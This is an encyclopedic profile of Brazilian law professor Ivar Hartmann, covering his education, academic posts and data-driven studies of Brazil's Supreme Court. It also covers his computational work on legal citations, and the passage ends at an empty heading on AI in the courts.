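# Ivar Hartmann: Career, Research and Public Positions of a Brazilian Law Professor

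## Who is Ivar Hartmann, and where has he studied and worked?

Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann is a Brazilian law professor who studies courts with large datasets and writes about online speech and the regulation of technology. He is an associate professor at Insper, a private higher education institution in São Paulo, where he has worked since 2021. Before that, he spent about eight years at FGV Direito Rio, the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school in Rio de Janeiro. There he coordinated Supremo em Números ("The Supreme Court in Numbers"), a project that built a database of Supreme Court cases and published reports from it. Notre Dame Law School's faculty page *Ivar A. Hartmann* lists him as Global Visiting Associate Professor of Law for fall 2026.

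The Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF) is Brazil's highest court. Its eleven justices review whether laws comply with the constitution, hear appeals from other courts and try some officials for crimes, so they receive a very large number of cases. Hartmann built a database on the court with Diego Werneck Arguelhes, a fellow law professor at Insper, and Evan Rosevear, a political scientist at the University of Southampton. It covers 2 million individual votes and 423,000 decisions since 1988, the year of Brazil's current constitution. The science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP called it the most complete ever built on the subject.

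That comes to more than 11,000 decisions a year on average. Legal scholars have usually studied courts by reading the famous rulings closely, but those are a small and probably atypical share of the decisions. With the votes in a database, a researcher can measure how often the justices disagree and which factors are associated with disagreement. Because the many routine cases can hide patterns in the contested ones, the three researchers set out to separate the most controversial cases so that differences among the justices would show.

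### Degrees in Porto Alegre, Cambridge and Rio

Hartmann earned a law degree and a master's in public law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUC-RS), in the southern city of Porto Alegre. His institutional profiles give no year for the law degree. The university's repository holds his master's dissertation, *e-codemocracia* (2009). Carlos Alberto Molinaro supervised it. The examining board also included Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet, a PUC-RS professor whom Hartmann thanked as his "godfather" in legal research, and Andreas Krell of the Federal University of Alagoas.

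Hartmann's dissertation is about environmental law and the internet. He argued that because knowledge about the environment is uncertain, the state cannot work out by itself how best to protect nature. It needs procedural rules that give people environmental information, a part in decisions and access to the courts. In his view, the internet makes each of these easier to provide because communication on it is immediate and decentralised, and he counted electronic court proceedings among the gains. He reasoned that if environmental protection depends on the internet in this way, access to it matters legally too. He concluded that internet access is a fundamental social right under the Brazilian constitution, with legal force beyond that of a policy goal.

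In this work, he also rejected the arguments, common in early writing about the internet, that states could not regulate it and that trying would be unwise. Platform regulation later became one of his main subjects. The work is legal theory, and its plan includes no court statistics. The first chapter relies on German scholarship and the second almost entirely on American authors.

The German material came from research in libraries and databases in Augsburg, Munich and Hannover, which Hartmann credited to the jurist Jörg Neuner and to DAAD, the German academic exchange service. CAPES, the Brazilian federal agency for graduate education, funded a scholarship. He published a condensed version in Portugal in 2011 and again in Brazil in *E-codemocracia* (Hartmann, 2015). The research was part of a funded project at PUC-RS whose members, including his supervisor, used the term "socio-environmental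 state". Hartmann kept the older German term, "environmental state", and explained in a footnote to the 2015 version, most of a page long, that he meant no criticism by it.

Hartmann also has an LL.M. (a master's in law) from Harvard Law School. None of his profiles gives a date for it, but the author note to the 2015 article shows that he held it by then. He probably earned it after the dissertation, since in the 2009 acknowledgements he thanks his German hosts and funders but does not mention Harvard. His Insper staff profile, *Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann*, lists scholarships from Harvard Law School, CAPES and DAAD.

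Hartmann earned his doctorate in public law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) with the thesis *Manifestação, honra e ódio na internet*, a title he translated as "Expression, honor and hate online". The university's copy shows that it was approved on 23 February 2018. Daniel Sarmento, a constitutional lawyer, supervised. Sarlet came from Porto Alegre to examine Hartmann for a second time, alongside Gustavo Binenbojm of UERJ and Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. The fifth member of the panel was Luís Roberto Barroso, who taught at UERJ and was also a sitting justice of the Supreme Court. Hartmann had been studying that court quantitatively for years, and his thesis is partly about its shortcomings.

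Hartmann's method had changed a great deal since 2009. He still proposed new legal rules, now for disputes over speech and reputation, but he first examined, mostly with quantitative techniques, how courts were handling them. He wrote that the most important part of the research would have been impossible without case data from the Rio de Janeiro state court. He also used statistics from the Supreme Court and the Superior Court of Justice, which makes the final rulings on non-constitutional federal law. He spent part of the doctorate at the University of Hamburg on a CAPES grant, hosted by Marion Albers.

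The opening pages of the thesis bear on Hartmann's later public role. The epigraph is from the literary critic Edward Said, for whom the whole point of an intellectual was "to be embarrassing, contrary, even unpleasant". In thanking Sarmento, his supervisor, Hartmann wrote that Sarmento had shown him how to serve Brazil by engaging with society's most urgent demands as well as by doing serious academic work.

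English-language pages give this degree different names. Notre Dame Law School lists a J.S.D., the American abbreviation for a research doctorate in law. Insper's English profile lists a Ph.D., as does his page at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body he is affiliated with. In Sarlet and Hartmann (2019), an English editorial in a law journal, both men signed as "S.J.D.", another form of the American title. All three are translations of one Brazilian degree, the *doutorado*, and are not evidence of a second doctorate.

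### FGV Direito Rio

The profiles also differ on when he started at FGV Direito Rio. Insper lists him there from 2012 to 2020, and IPIE from 2013 to 2020. The acknowledgements in his thesis support the earlier year. Hartmann mentions there that he had coordinated Supremo em Números for five and a half years, and if he wrote that around the time of his defence, he took the project on in the second half of 2012. Both dates may be right. Insper describes him as professor and researcher over the whole period and IPIE only as professor, so he may have begun in research and started teaching a year later. Either way, he did the entire doctorate, about four years by his own count, while working at FGV, which he called his home as a researcher.

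He credited Joaquim Falcão, a law professor there, with bringing him into the school and the project and shaping his experience of both. He also thanked colleagues, including Arguelhes, who was later his co-author on the Supreme Court database and his colleague again in São Paulo.

Hartmann coordinated three units at the school, of which Supremo em Números has the clearest public record. In *Supremo em Números*, a slide presentation for FGV, Almeida described the unit's mission as using technology "to advance legal knowledge through data science" by finding and explaining patterns that matter to civil society as well as to academics. By then the database held information on more than 30 million judicial proceedings, far more than the Supreme Court's own caseload. The team had also collected hundreds of thousands of items from the Electoral court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE), which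 runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them.

The team mixed people from different backgrounds. Hartmann singled out Daniel Chada, a data scientist, as someone whose skill in that field he was still trying to match. Much of the work did not need elaborate mathematics. Under the heading "The high impact of simple analyses", Almeida presented a series of charts on the vista request (*pedido de vista*), by which a justice asks for more time to study a case and so suspends the judgment. The hard part of measuring these suspensions is getting the dates for every case, because calculating their length from the dates is simple.

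The second unit was the Núcleo de Ciência de Dados Jurídicos, or legal data science unit. Insper translates its name as "Data and Decision Sciences Center", which can make it look like a different body. The Portuguese name suggests that it applied data science to legal material, as Supremo em Números did, but without focusing on one court. Neither version of the Insper profile describes the unit's projects or gives the dates when he led it, so it is hard to tell its work apart from that of Supremo em Números.

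The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) studies how information and communication technologies affect law, society and culture, a general field Hartmann had been writing about since Porto Alegre. According to FGV Direito Rio's *Center for Technology and Society*, its research now covers internet governance, data protection and cybersecurity, the regulation of digital platforms, digital infrastructure, artificial intelligence and data science. The centre also commits itself to values including transparency, democracy, fundamental rights and non-discrimination. This describes the centre since Hartmann left, and some of its projects, such as a review of transparency commitments by the ten most downloaded social media apps in Brazil, date from after his time. Two short accounts of his career from outside Brazil, by Notre Dame Law School and IPIE, mention the centre but not Supremo em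 Números.

### Insper, the journal and the visiting posts

Hartmann moved to São Paulo in 2021. He holds an "exclusive dedication" appointment on Insper's teaching and research track, and has continued his research on the Supreme Court. He and Arguelhes were both at Insper by the time they and Rosevear assembled the votes and decisions described above, and the three published an article on the court's dissenting votes in 2024. According to IPIE, Hartmann has also appeared before the Supreme Court as a law professor and before the Brazilian Congress, where he presented research on free speech, online misinformation and the regulation of artificial intelligence.

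Hartmann has kept one older tie to Porto Alegre through both moves. He is executive coordinator of *Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça* ("Fundamental Rights and Justice"), a law journal that the PUC-RS graduate programme has run since 2007. He held the post by the first half of 2017, when the masthead listed him under that title and put Sarlet in charge of the scientific side (Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça, 2017). The two also signed that issue's opening note, *Editorial* (Sarlet and Hartmann, 2017), which lists Hartmann as "Msc." because his doctorate was still some months away.

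The journal had just changed publishers, from HS Editora in Porto Alegre to Fórum in Belo Horizonte, and it now comes out twice a year. *Editorial* (Sarlet and Hartmann, 2024) marked its fiftieth regular issue, which included a book review by Molinaro, Hartmann's former supervisor. Insper lists the journal's grade as A1, the highest in Qualis, CAPES's ranking of academic journals. CAPES uses the ranking when it evaluates Brazilian graduate programmes.

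Notre Dame Law School lists Hartmann as a former visiting researcher at the University of Sussex in England and the Becker Friedman Institute for Economics at the University of Chicago, and as a former visiting professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and the Catholic University of Lisbon. It gives no dates for these positions. His Notre Dame appointment is for a single teaching term, and Insper remains his home institution.

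Hartmann belongs to three research networks concerned with the internet. He helped found the Platform Governance Research Network, which brings together academics who study how online platforms set and enforce rules and how governments regulate them. He sits on the membership committee of the Global Internet Governance Academic Network. He is also an affiliate of the International Panel on the Information Environment, whose members study threats to the quality of information online. MediaWell's *Ivar A. Hartmann*, a profile on a site of the Social Science Research Council in New York, lists the same three affiliations and features four of his works. In one of them, on a right to free internet access, he returns to the claim he made at the end of his master's dissertation.

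The fullest count of his publications comes from IPIE, which credits him with 12 books, 41 journal articles and 12 book chapters. The page is undated but cites a 2024 edition of a citation ranking, so the figures are from 2024 at the earliest. They leave out at least some of his later work, such as a 2026 article on the courts and disinformation in Brazil's 2022 election.

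## What did his data show about Brazil's Supreme Court?

Hartmann's three main studies of the Supreme Court draw on the court's online dockets, which list each step in a case and its date. Two cover the whole court over decades, and the third uses a small random sample. The studies deal with how justices delay cases, which criminal cases belong in the court, and how often the justices disagree. Other scholars have disputed parts of this work, and one justice attacked some of it in a vote.

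### The database and its reports

Rosevear, Hartmann and Arguelhes (2024) describe the latest version of the data in *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court*. Programs scraped (automatically copied) the basic facts and all docket entries of every case from the court's website. Another program then used this material to identify how each justice had voted. Hartmann had published research on an earlier version in 2016.

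Supremo em Números was already running when Hartmann took over as coordinator. Joaquim Falcão, Pablo de Camargo Cerdeira and Arguelhes wrote its first report, *O Múltiplo Supremo* ("The Multiple Supreme Court"), which came out in 2011. At least four more came out while he was coordinator: on the court and the federation (2013), on time (2014), on the public prosecution service (2015) and on special jurisdiction (2017). He wrote the 2014 report, *O Supremo e o tempo* ("The Supreme Court and Time"), with Falcão and Vitor Chaves. Venceslau (2025), in *A velocidade da revisão judicial responsiva*, places that report among the studies that trace the court's agenda to the powers of individual justices. Hartmann's best-known work on vista requests is about one of those powers.

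### Vista requests

When the full court judges a case in person, the justices vote in a set order. The reporter, whom the court picks at random when the case arrives, votes first. The others then vote in order of seniority, starting with the newest, and the president votes last. Until a few years ago, any of them could stop the voting with a vista request and bring the case back when they pleased. The court's rules set a deadline, but nobody enforced it.

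Arguelhes and Hartmann (2017), in *Timing Control without Docket Control*, concluded that workload could not explain the long delays from vista requests. Overwork would have been an innocent explanation, and a plausible one in a court that decides tens of thousands of cases a year. They tested it on a database of more than 1.5 million cases. Daniel Chada's software found the vista requests in the dockets, and Gabriel Dias checked hundreds of cases to improve it. Arguelhes and Hartmann then compared how long the requests lasted with other activities that also depend on a justice's caseload and efficiency. If overwork were the cause, a justice who held vista requests for a long time should have been slow at those other tasks too.

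Vista requests lasted 346 days on average between 1988 and 2013, with a median of 120 days, according to figures Venceslau takes from the paper. A minority of very long requests raised the average. The rule at the time was that the justice should bring the case back by the second ordinary session after the request, and even the median was well past that deadline. Hartmann also counted vista requests at the Electoral court. They were rare there, occurring in 1.17% of the cases filed between January 2006 and May 2017, and shorter, averaging 67 days.

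The data firmly showed that a justice could take a case off the agenda indefinitely, whatever the rules said, and this finding does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. Arguelhes and Hartmann also thought that some justices were waiting for friendlier colleagues or a better political moment, but they claimed only "initial evidence" for this. Fonseca and Moreira (2019), in *Poderes Individuais de Agenda como Instrumento de Negociação Coletiva*, summarise that evidence as two patterns: requests became more frequent shortly before a justice retired, and cases tended to come back around the time a new justice joined.

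Both papers discuss the Brazilian Bar Association's challenge to corporate donations to election campaigns, which the court was hearing in April 2014. Justice Gilmar Mendes made a vista request after five colleagues had joined the reporter, Luiz Fux, in voting against the donations, which was already a majority of the eleven justices. Mendes kept the case for about a year and a half, said publicly that he did not plan to meet the deadline, and made his own position clear. Fonseca and Moreira accept that the delay was strategic, but they doubt that he was waiting for a new colleague, because close votes are rare and one newcomer would seldom change the result. They think he wanted to stop the case for good.

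Fonseca and Moreira also ran their own test, based on when in the voting order justices make their requests. Justices who only want to study a case should make requests equally often at every position. Those who want to block a result should make them mostly near the end, when they can see it coming, and those who want to bargain should make them in the middle, when they can guess the outcome and still have colleagues left to persuade. In constitutional challenges to laws that the full court judged between 1988 and 2015, requests were most likely in the middle. Fonseca and Moreira conclude that bargaining is the main motive.

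This counts against the idea that justices mostly make vista requests to study the case. It is weaker evidence against blocking as a motive, since a justice who can already guess the outcome has no reason to wait for the last votes. The test covers when justices make requests, not how long they keep the cases, so it doesn't affect the finding on indefinite delay.

On 15 April 2015, while Mendes still had the campaign finance case, Arguelhes and Hartmann published "Pedido de vista é poder de veto" ("A vista request is a veto power") in Folha de São Paulo. Three days later the newspaper ran "Vista não é veto" ("A vista is not a veto"), which was probably an editorial, since Arguelhes and Hartmann list it under the newspaper's own name. Mendes defended himself the same month, saying that his request had allowed the debate to mature.

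The second title was literally right, in that Mendes did bring the case back and voted in September 2015 to keep corporate donations. But the 2014 election had already passed, and for that election his delay had the same effect as a veto. Hartmann told the journalists Anjos and Fonseca (2018) that Mendes had decided alone that the court would not rule in time, and that no other constitutional court gives a single justice such power over timing.

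By 2022 the deadline had changed to 30 days, but there was still nothing to enforce it. In December of that year the court extended it to 90 days and made the return automatic, so the case can proceed when the time runs out even if the justice is not ready. Venceslau concludes that only the reporter can now hold up a case indefinitely alone, because no deadline applies to releasing it for a first vote.

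Justices still have other ways to slow a case. When they vote online, any of them can have the case moved to an in-person session, where the voting starts again. Venceslau found that 72% of the cases from 2020 to 2022 in which a justice did this had not reached a final in-person ruling on the merits. She also compares two similar challenges to decrees by President Jair Bolsonaro that cut civil society's role in federal councils. One took 528 days and the other 1,343, and she attributes the gap mainly to one justice's tactics, including vista requests. This comparison illustrates a single justice's power to delay better than the campaign finance case does, because the faster case gives some idea of how long the slower one might otherwise have taken.

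### Special jurisdiction

Another vista request held up the court's decision on special jurisdiction, the rule under which members of Congress and some other officials stand trial in higher courts. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, later one of Hartmann's doctoral examiners, had proposed narrowing the rule so that the Supreme Court would try members of Congress only for crimes committed during their term and connected to the office. Justice Dias Toffoli stopped the vote and released the case about four months later.

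To see how much difference Barroso's reading would make, the FGV team applied his test to a random sample of 107 of the roughly 500 criminal cases filed in the court between January 2007 and December 2016. They estimated that 19 in 20 cases would have gone to lower courts, according to the political news site Congresso em Foco.

With a sample of 107 cases, the 95% margin of error is a little under 4 percentage points either way. The standard error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 2.1 points when *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 107. Because the team sampled more than a fifth of all the cases, a correction multiplies the error by √((500 − 107)/(500 − 1)), or about 0.89, which brings it down to 1.9 points. The margin is twice that. A method that allows for the fact that a share cannot go above 100% gives a slightly lopsided range of roughly 90% to 98%,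 which means that between 450 and 490 of the 500 cases would have left the court.

So chance is a minor problem, and classification is a bigger one, since someone has to judge whether a crime was connected to the office and another reader might judge differently. The estimate also counts cases rather than the hours spent on them. The trial over the *mensalão*, a scandal about payments to members of Congress, alone took 53 sessions over four and a half months, so a court that kept only one case in 20 could still spend a lot of time on those cases.

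Hartmann said the result surprised him. He expected the change to free up time in the court's two five-member panels, but not to transform the court immediately. He wanted to go well beyond Barroso's proposal. He told Anjos and Fonseca that trial judges should hear these cases whoever the defendant is, with possible exceptions for the president of the Republic and the president of the Supreme Court. He wanted a constitutional amendment that would leave the privilege to at most a handful of people.

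He blamed the rule, not the justices. Cases moved between courts as politicians won, lost or resigned their seats, and the Supreme Court often had to give one up before reaching the merits. By his account, only one criminal case in 20 had both begun there as an investigation and ended there with a judgment on the merits. (This is a different count from the 19 in 20 above.) When the interviewers pointed out that under 1% of the cases ended in conviction, he replied that nobody had figures for white-collar convictions in the trial courts, so there was nothing to compare it with. He thought the worst effect of the privilege was the idea that some Brazilians are above the law.

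In May 2018 the court adopted Barroso's reading. It added that once the evidence is in and the court has called for closing arguments, the case stays in the same court even if the defendant leaves office. Mendes agreed with the second part but objected to the first. In his vote in *Questão de Ordem na Ação Penal 937 Rio de Janeiro*, he conceded that special jurisdiction had become unsustainable in practice, but argued that the court could not reinterpret the constitution just because a rule was inconvenient. The court had applied special jurisdiction to all kinds of crime since at least 1964, and later constitutions had repeated the wording when that reading was well known. He said that Congress could change the rule, and that the court was rewriting it.

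In his vote in the judgment, Mendes criticized the FGV study by name, saying that people always brought it up to show that the court was ineffective in criminal cases and accusing it of distorting information. He complained that its figures had reached the newspaper O Globo one day after the court sent the question to all eleven justices. The rule the court adopted mentions no statistics. In the 2025 article *Foro por prerrogativa de função*, Mendes recalls Barroso's reasons as equality before the law and the worry that politicians were choosing their court and delaying their cases until time ran out.

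Mendes took most of his argument against the study from the legal scholar Lenio Streck, whom he quoted for pages. Some of Streck's points are good. The team had measured the length of criminal cases using only those that had finished, so a court would look slower as it cleared more of its oldest cases. They had counted many cases that the prosecutors themselves had asked to close as wins for the defence. They had also not separated the cases that expired because of the court from those that expired because police investigations took too long. Streck added that the Supreme Court's single trial replaces a whole chain of appeals, so it should be compared with the entire chain.

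These problems make the study's figures on speed and outcomes less reliable. They don't affect the 19-in-20 estimate, which is about where cases would go rather than how the court handled them. In the 2018 interview, Hartmann took a position close to Streck's on the comparison with trial courts, saying the two settings were too different for anyone simply to call the Supreme Court slow.

The court later changed the rule in two cases that came before the justices in 2024, with Mendes as reporter. The crime must still be connected to the office, but the higher court now keeps jurisdiction after the official leaves, even if the investigation starts only then. Mendes had argued that the 2018 version combined the most restrictive parts of two older rules and still let a politician escape the court by resigning early enough. The new rule removes much of the movement between courts that Hartmann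 had complained about, but it does so by keeping cases in the higher courts, the opposite of what he wanted. The 19-in-20 estimate no longer applies, because cases against former officials can now stay in the Supreme Court or begin there.

### Dissenting votes

In their 2024 article, Rosevear and colleagues examined how often and when individual justices vote against the majority. Most earlier studies had used only one type of case, the direct constitutional challenge to a law, which makes up 1.5% of the court's collective decisions. The three authors used their whole database, which covers every type of case that the full court or one of its panels decided up to July 2023 and includes votes by 36 justices.

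About 90% of the decisions were unanimous, and another 8% had a single dissenter. The full court, which gets the harder cases, was unanimous 74% of the time, and one changed vote could have reversed the outcome in only 1% of its decisions. In the United States, the Supreme Court has been unanimous in fewer than half of its recent decisions, but it chooses its cases, while Brazil's court must deal with large numbers of routine appeals.

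Justice Marco Aurélio, who sat from 1990 to 2021, cast 34,384 of the roughly 52,000 dissenting votes, or about two-thirds. He dissented in 16.8% of his votes, while the next highest rate, André Mendonça's, was 2.4%.

The authors used logistic regression to separate the other influences. This method estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a vote is a dissent while holding the rest constant. They ran the analysis with and without Marco Aurélio. The table gives some of the results for the full court, where about 4% of votes were dissents.

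| Factor | Change in chance of dissent, all justices (percentage points) | Without Marco Aurélio |
|---|---|---|
| The court's president is the reporter | +13.0 | +2.8 |
| A justice made a vista request in the case | +4.9 | +3.9 |
| Television carried the session | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| One point more on a five-point scale of legal complexity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| A majority had already formed | −1.1 | −0.4 |
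| The voting justice is a woman | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| The voting justice had no judicial career (compared with a career judge) | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| The same president appointed the voting justice and the reporter | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| 100 more new cases for the justice in the previous month | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The authors treat a vista request as a sign that a case matters. They were surprised that career judges dissented more in the full court than colleagues from outside the judiciary, because civil law countries such as Brazil usually train judges to value consensus. They advise caution about the result for women, since Brazil has appointed only three to the court.

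Some of these results depend heavily on Marco Aurélio's votes. In the main analysis, Rosevear and colleagues found that justices in the full court were less likely to dissent when the president who appointed them had also appointed the reporter, and they took this as support for earlier studies of voting groups. The effect reverses without Marco Aurélio's votes and disappears across all the court's decisions, so it is hard to treat as a general fact about the court.

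The workload result holds up better. The number of new cases made almost no difference to how often justices went along with the reporter, although tired judges might be expected to do so more in a court with so many cases. The authors suggest that the justices' large staffs absorb the extra work. Workload had also failed to explain the long vista requests in 2017.

The model describes averages much better than it predicts dissent. It classifies 98% of votes correctly, but predicting that no justice ever dissents would be almost as accurate. It identifies about 20% of the dissents, and under 1% without Marco Aurélio. Most of what leads the other justices to dissent in a particular case is therefore missing from the data. The measure of ideology is also crude, because it classifies each justice as either progressive or conservative.

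The authors also had to drop some decisions their program could not read. The largest group, 1,717 rulings, came from cases that stopped partway through the voting and resumed after some justices had retired, sometimes years later. The authors think these cases were probably more politically important than average.

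## How has he used computers to analyse legal texts, and what does he say about AI in courts?

Hartmann has worked with computer scientists to analyse the text of court decisions since at least 2015. The main results are two papers from 2022. For one, law students marked up Supreme Court decisions to train software to find citations in them. The other ranks decisions of the Superior Court of Justice by how later decisions cite them. Both papers use software to study courts, not to decide cases.

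In 2015 Hartmann and Daniel Chada pointed out that Supreme Court justices get through their caseload partly by copying text from one decision into the next. In the thesis *Extracting Reliable Information From Large Collections of Legal Decisions* (2022), computer scientist Fernando Correia credits them with noticing this first. Correia thanks Hartmann for introducing him to law, and Hartmann sat on the committee that examined the thesis. Correia measured the copying in decisions that a justice makes alone, which are more than 80% of the court's output. Over 90% of these decisions from 2018 were new when he compared whole texts, but only about a quarter of their content was new when he compared sentences.

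Also in 2015, Hartmann co-wrote a conference paper on using visual displays to understand large legal datasets. The publication database csauthors lists a 2016 article in a computer graphics journal, *Dealing with Multiple Requirements in Geometric Arrangements*, which, judging by its title, is about laying out shapes rather than law.

### Teaching software to find citations

Brazilian justices cite earlier cases in no fixed format. Correia and his colleagues first tried a simple program that looked for one of the Supreme Court's 72 case classes followed by a number. The program could find the case, but couldn't identify which ruling the justice meant if the court had ruled several times in that case. References to books were even harder to identify. Justice Luiz Fux, for example, wrote a book called *Mandado de segurança*, which is also the name of a type of lawsuit, so a program has to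 use context to distinguish an author from a judge and a title from a case.

For *Fine-grained legal entity annotation* (2022), Correia, Hartmann, José Luiz Nunes, the computer scientist Hélio Lopes and others used human annotations to train the software to make these distinctions. They picked 764 decisions from 2009 to 2018, half by single justices and half by the panels or the full court, and split the long ones, which gave 1,363 excerpts. The annotators were 139 law students at FGV, who did the work as part of programming courses. They practised on ten documents that experienced researchers had also marked. In the main task, they marked four broad categories and then the parts inside three of them.

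| Category | Parts that students marked inside it | Number in the final collection |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Case class, case number, place of origin, court, reporting justice, type of decision, date of judgment, date of publication | 9,108 |
| Academic citation | Author, co-author, title, title of the collection, publisher, year | 1,775 |
| Legislative reference | Legal act, institution, origin, section, paragraph, subsection, clause | 10,229 |
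| Person | None | 11,943 |

One decision cites the precedent "Inq 2126, Relator Sepúlveda Pertence, Pleno, DJe 26.04.2007". "Inq" is the case class (a criminal inquiry), 2126 is the case number, Sepúlveda Pertence is the reporting justice, "Pleno" means the full court, and the rest gives the publication date.

The team used Cohen's kappa to check whether the students understood the categories in the same way. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, and is calculated as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of words on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, two students who agreed on 85% of the words, when chance would give 50%, would have a kappa of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. About 85% of the words in the decisions belong to no category and are easy to agree on, so the team left every word that both students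 had skipped out of the calculation.

The team kept only the work of students whose average kappa was above 0.7, which left 95 contributors. The 0.7 figure was therefore a cutoff, although *Reconhecimento de Entidades Nomeadas no Domínio Legal*, a survey of the field by Souza, Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), gives it as the average. Where the remaining students disagreed about a word, the majority decided.

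The resulting collection probably contains 594 excerpts, though it is usually described as 594 decisions. In one passage Correia counts 595 excerpts from 532 decisions, and the averages in the thesis work out at 594 excerpts. The excerpts contain about 1.78 million words and punctuation marks. The academic citations are the weakest part, because only 54% of them have their inner parts marked. Many students in the second of the two groups had dropped out.

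The team then trained two kinds of model. The first, a conditional random field (CRF), labels each word while taking account of the labels around it. The second adds a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions before the CRF chooses the labels. The usual score for this task is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked passages that are correct) with recall (the share of real items the model finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). If a text cites 100 laws and the model marks 90 passages, 81 of them correctly, precision is 90%, recall is 81% and F1 is about 85%.

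Souza and colleagues report an F1 of 90% for both models. Correia says the model with the neural network was better at the four broad categories, scoring above 90%, and the plain CRF was better at the parts inside them. He adds that they had no conclusive test of whether the differences were significant.

Correia later used software trained on this collection to search the single-justice decisions from 2000 to 2018. It found about 1.6 precedents per decision in 2000 and 6.7 in 2013. Decisions also grew longer, which could account for some of the rise. The software was also trained on decisions from 2009 or later, so it may have missed more citations in the older ones.

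### Ranking corporate law precedents

Correia, Nunes and others had already used the simpler program to map citations among 1,152,963 Supreme Court decisions, in *An Exploratory Analysis of Precedent Relevance in the Brazilian Supreme Court Rulings* (2019). In *A quantitative approach to ranking corporate law precedents* (2022), Nunes and Hartmann applied the idea to the Superior Court of Justice, which issued 282,040 corporate law decisions between 2008 and 2018. Insper's *Análise de redes revela jurisprudência do STJ* (2021) explains that the court keeps no standard record of the precedents each decision cites. The two researchers therefore noted the citations in 80 decisions by hand and used them to calibrate a program that found the citations in the rest.

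In the network Nunes and Hartmann built, each decision is a point and each citation is an arrow from a newer decision to an older one. The simplest ranking would count the arrows pointing to each decision. They also used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages and which gives a citation more weight if it comes from a highly ranked decision.

Suppose decision B cites an older decision, A, and three newer decisions, C, D and E, cite B. On a simple count, B ranks above A, with three citations to one. PageRank gives every decision one point, then adds 85% (the usual setting) of the score of each decision that cites it. A decision that cites several others splits this contribution equally among them, but no decision in this example cites more than one.

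- C, D and E have 1 point each, because nothing cites them.
- B has 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 points.
- A has 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02 points.

A now comes first, because its only citation is from the most cited decision in the network. Dividing the points by their total of 10.57 gives shares of 0.38 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.09 for each of the others.

The ranking depends on the formula, though. Nunes and Hartmann also calculated authority scores, which are higher for a decision when the decisions citing it also cite other leading cases. In this invented network, B would have the whole authority score and A would have none.

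In the real network, the top decision was Special Appeal 975.834, a 2007 case from the state of Rio Grande do Sul. It concerns an old arrangement under which people who bought a landline could also become shareholders in the phone company. The other leading decisions were about the same arrangement. Insper reports that the three most important clusters all dealt with it and made up 28.9% of the corporate law cases with citations. The top decision was not the first on the question, although specialists often assume that coming first makes a precedent important. The ranking leaves out *súmulas*, the short statements of settled case law that Brazilian courts publish to guide later rulings.

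The telephone cases reveal much more about the court's workload than about corporate law, because thousands of customers had nearly the same dispute and each new ruling could cite the same few precedents. A difficult ruling on how shareholders can remove a director might matter far more to companies but attract few citations. The score also counts a citation equally whether the decision follows the precedent or explains why it doesn't apply. Recent decisions have had less time to collect citations. Many Brazilian companies settle their disputes in private arbitration, which the court's data doesn't include.

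Hartmann and Nunes had a way to avoid the first problem. *Panorama do Direito Empresarial no Superior Tribunal de Justiça* (Lima Junior, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021), a short book from the same FGV project, presents the most cited precedents both with and without the telephone cases. De Souza, Finger and colleagues (2023) have since studied ranking measures for the Supreme Court in *Selecting and ranking leading cases in Brazilian Supreme Court decisions*.

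### What others have done with the data

Researchers have used the decisions that Supremo em Números collected to study questions its own team did not ask. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues, 2025) used them to study binding precedents (*súmulas vinculantes*), which the Supreme Court has been able to issue since a 2004 reform and which lower courts and public bodies must follow. Binding precedents are meant to stop the same dispute from reaching the court repeatedly, so citations of each one should eventually fall. Citations of the five in the study, which include rules on handcuffs and on defence lawyers' access to evidence, kept rising.

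To see whether a binding precedent had changed anything, the researchers needed similar cases from before it existed, and they couldn't find these by searching for citations to it. They trained models on 29,743 decisions that do cite a binding precedent, but removed the citations so that the models had to recognise the subject from the rest of the text. Then they ran the models on 634,068 decisions in administrative law, criminal law and criminal procedure. Nobody had labelled this larger set, so they had to check the results partly by reading decisions.

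TF-IDF, the simplest method, did slightly better than two neural networks on the standard measures. It gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the fewer other documents contain it. The neural networks, however, picked up some important legal events that TF-IDF missed. Tinarrage and colleagues found five likely reasons for the continuing flow of cases, in a different mix for each precedent. The collection is not public, but the project gave them access and Nunes helped them navigate it.

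*Evaluating LLM In-Context Few-Shot Learning on Legal Entity Annotation Task* (Rego, 2024) used the students' annotations to test six large language models. The models received instructions and a few marked examples instead of being trained on the task. The best one reached an F1 of 0.76 on 53 documents. That is well below the 90% of the 2022 models, which had learned from thousands of examples, but this method needed far less human work. More examples in the prompt helped two of the six models and made one worse.

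All of these scores come from older generations of software. Models based on BERT, a type of neural network that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, have performed best on Portuguese legal text since about 2020. They have also been trained on harder material. *CDJUR-BR* (2023), by Brito and colleagues, covers 1,216 documents and 21 types of item, including evidence, penalties and people's roles in a case, and the best model averaged only 58% on it. By 2026, according to the updated survey by Souza and colleagues, a Portuguese BERT model reached 96% on a new collection of 560 bills, court decisions and laws.

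Some of the older scores were probably too high. The survey describes 2025 work by Rafael Nunes, one of its co-authors, who removed sentences that appeared in both the training and test material of a well-known Portuguese collection and corrected doubtful labels. The results of 18 of 22 models changed significantly. The 2022 scores could have the same problem, because the Supreme Court copies so much text from one decision to another.

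### AI in the courts

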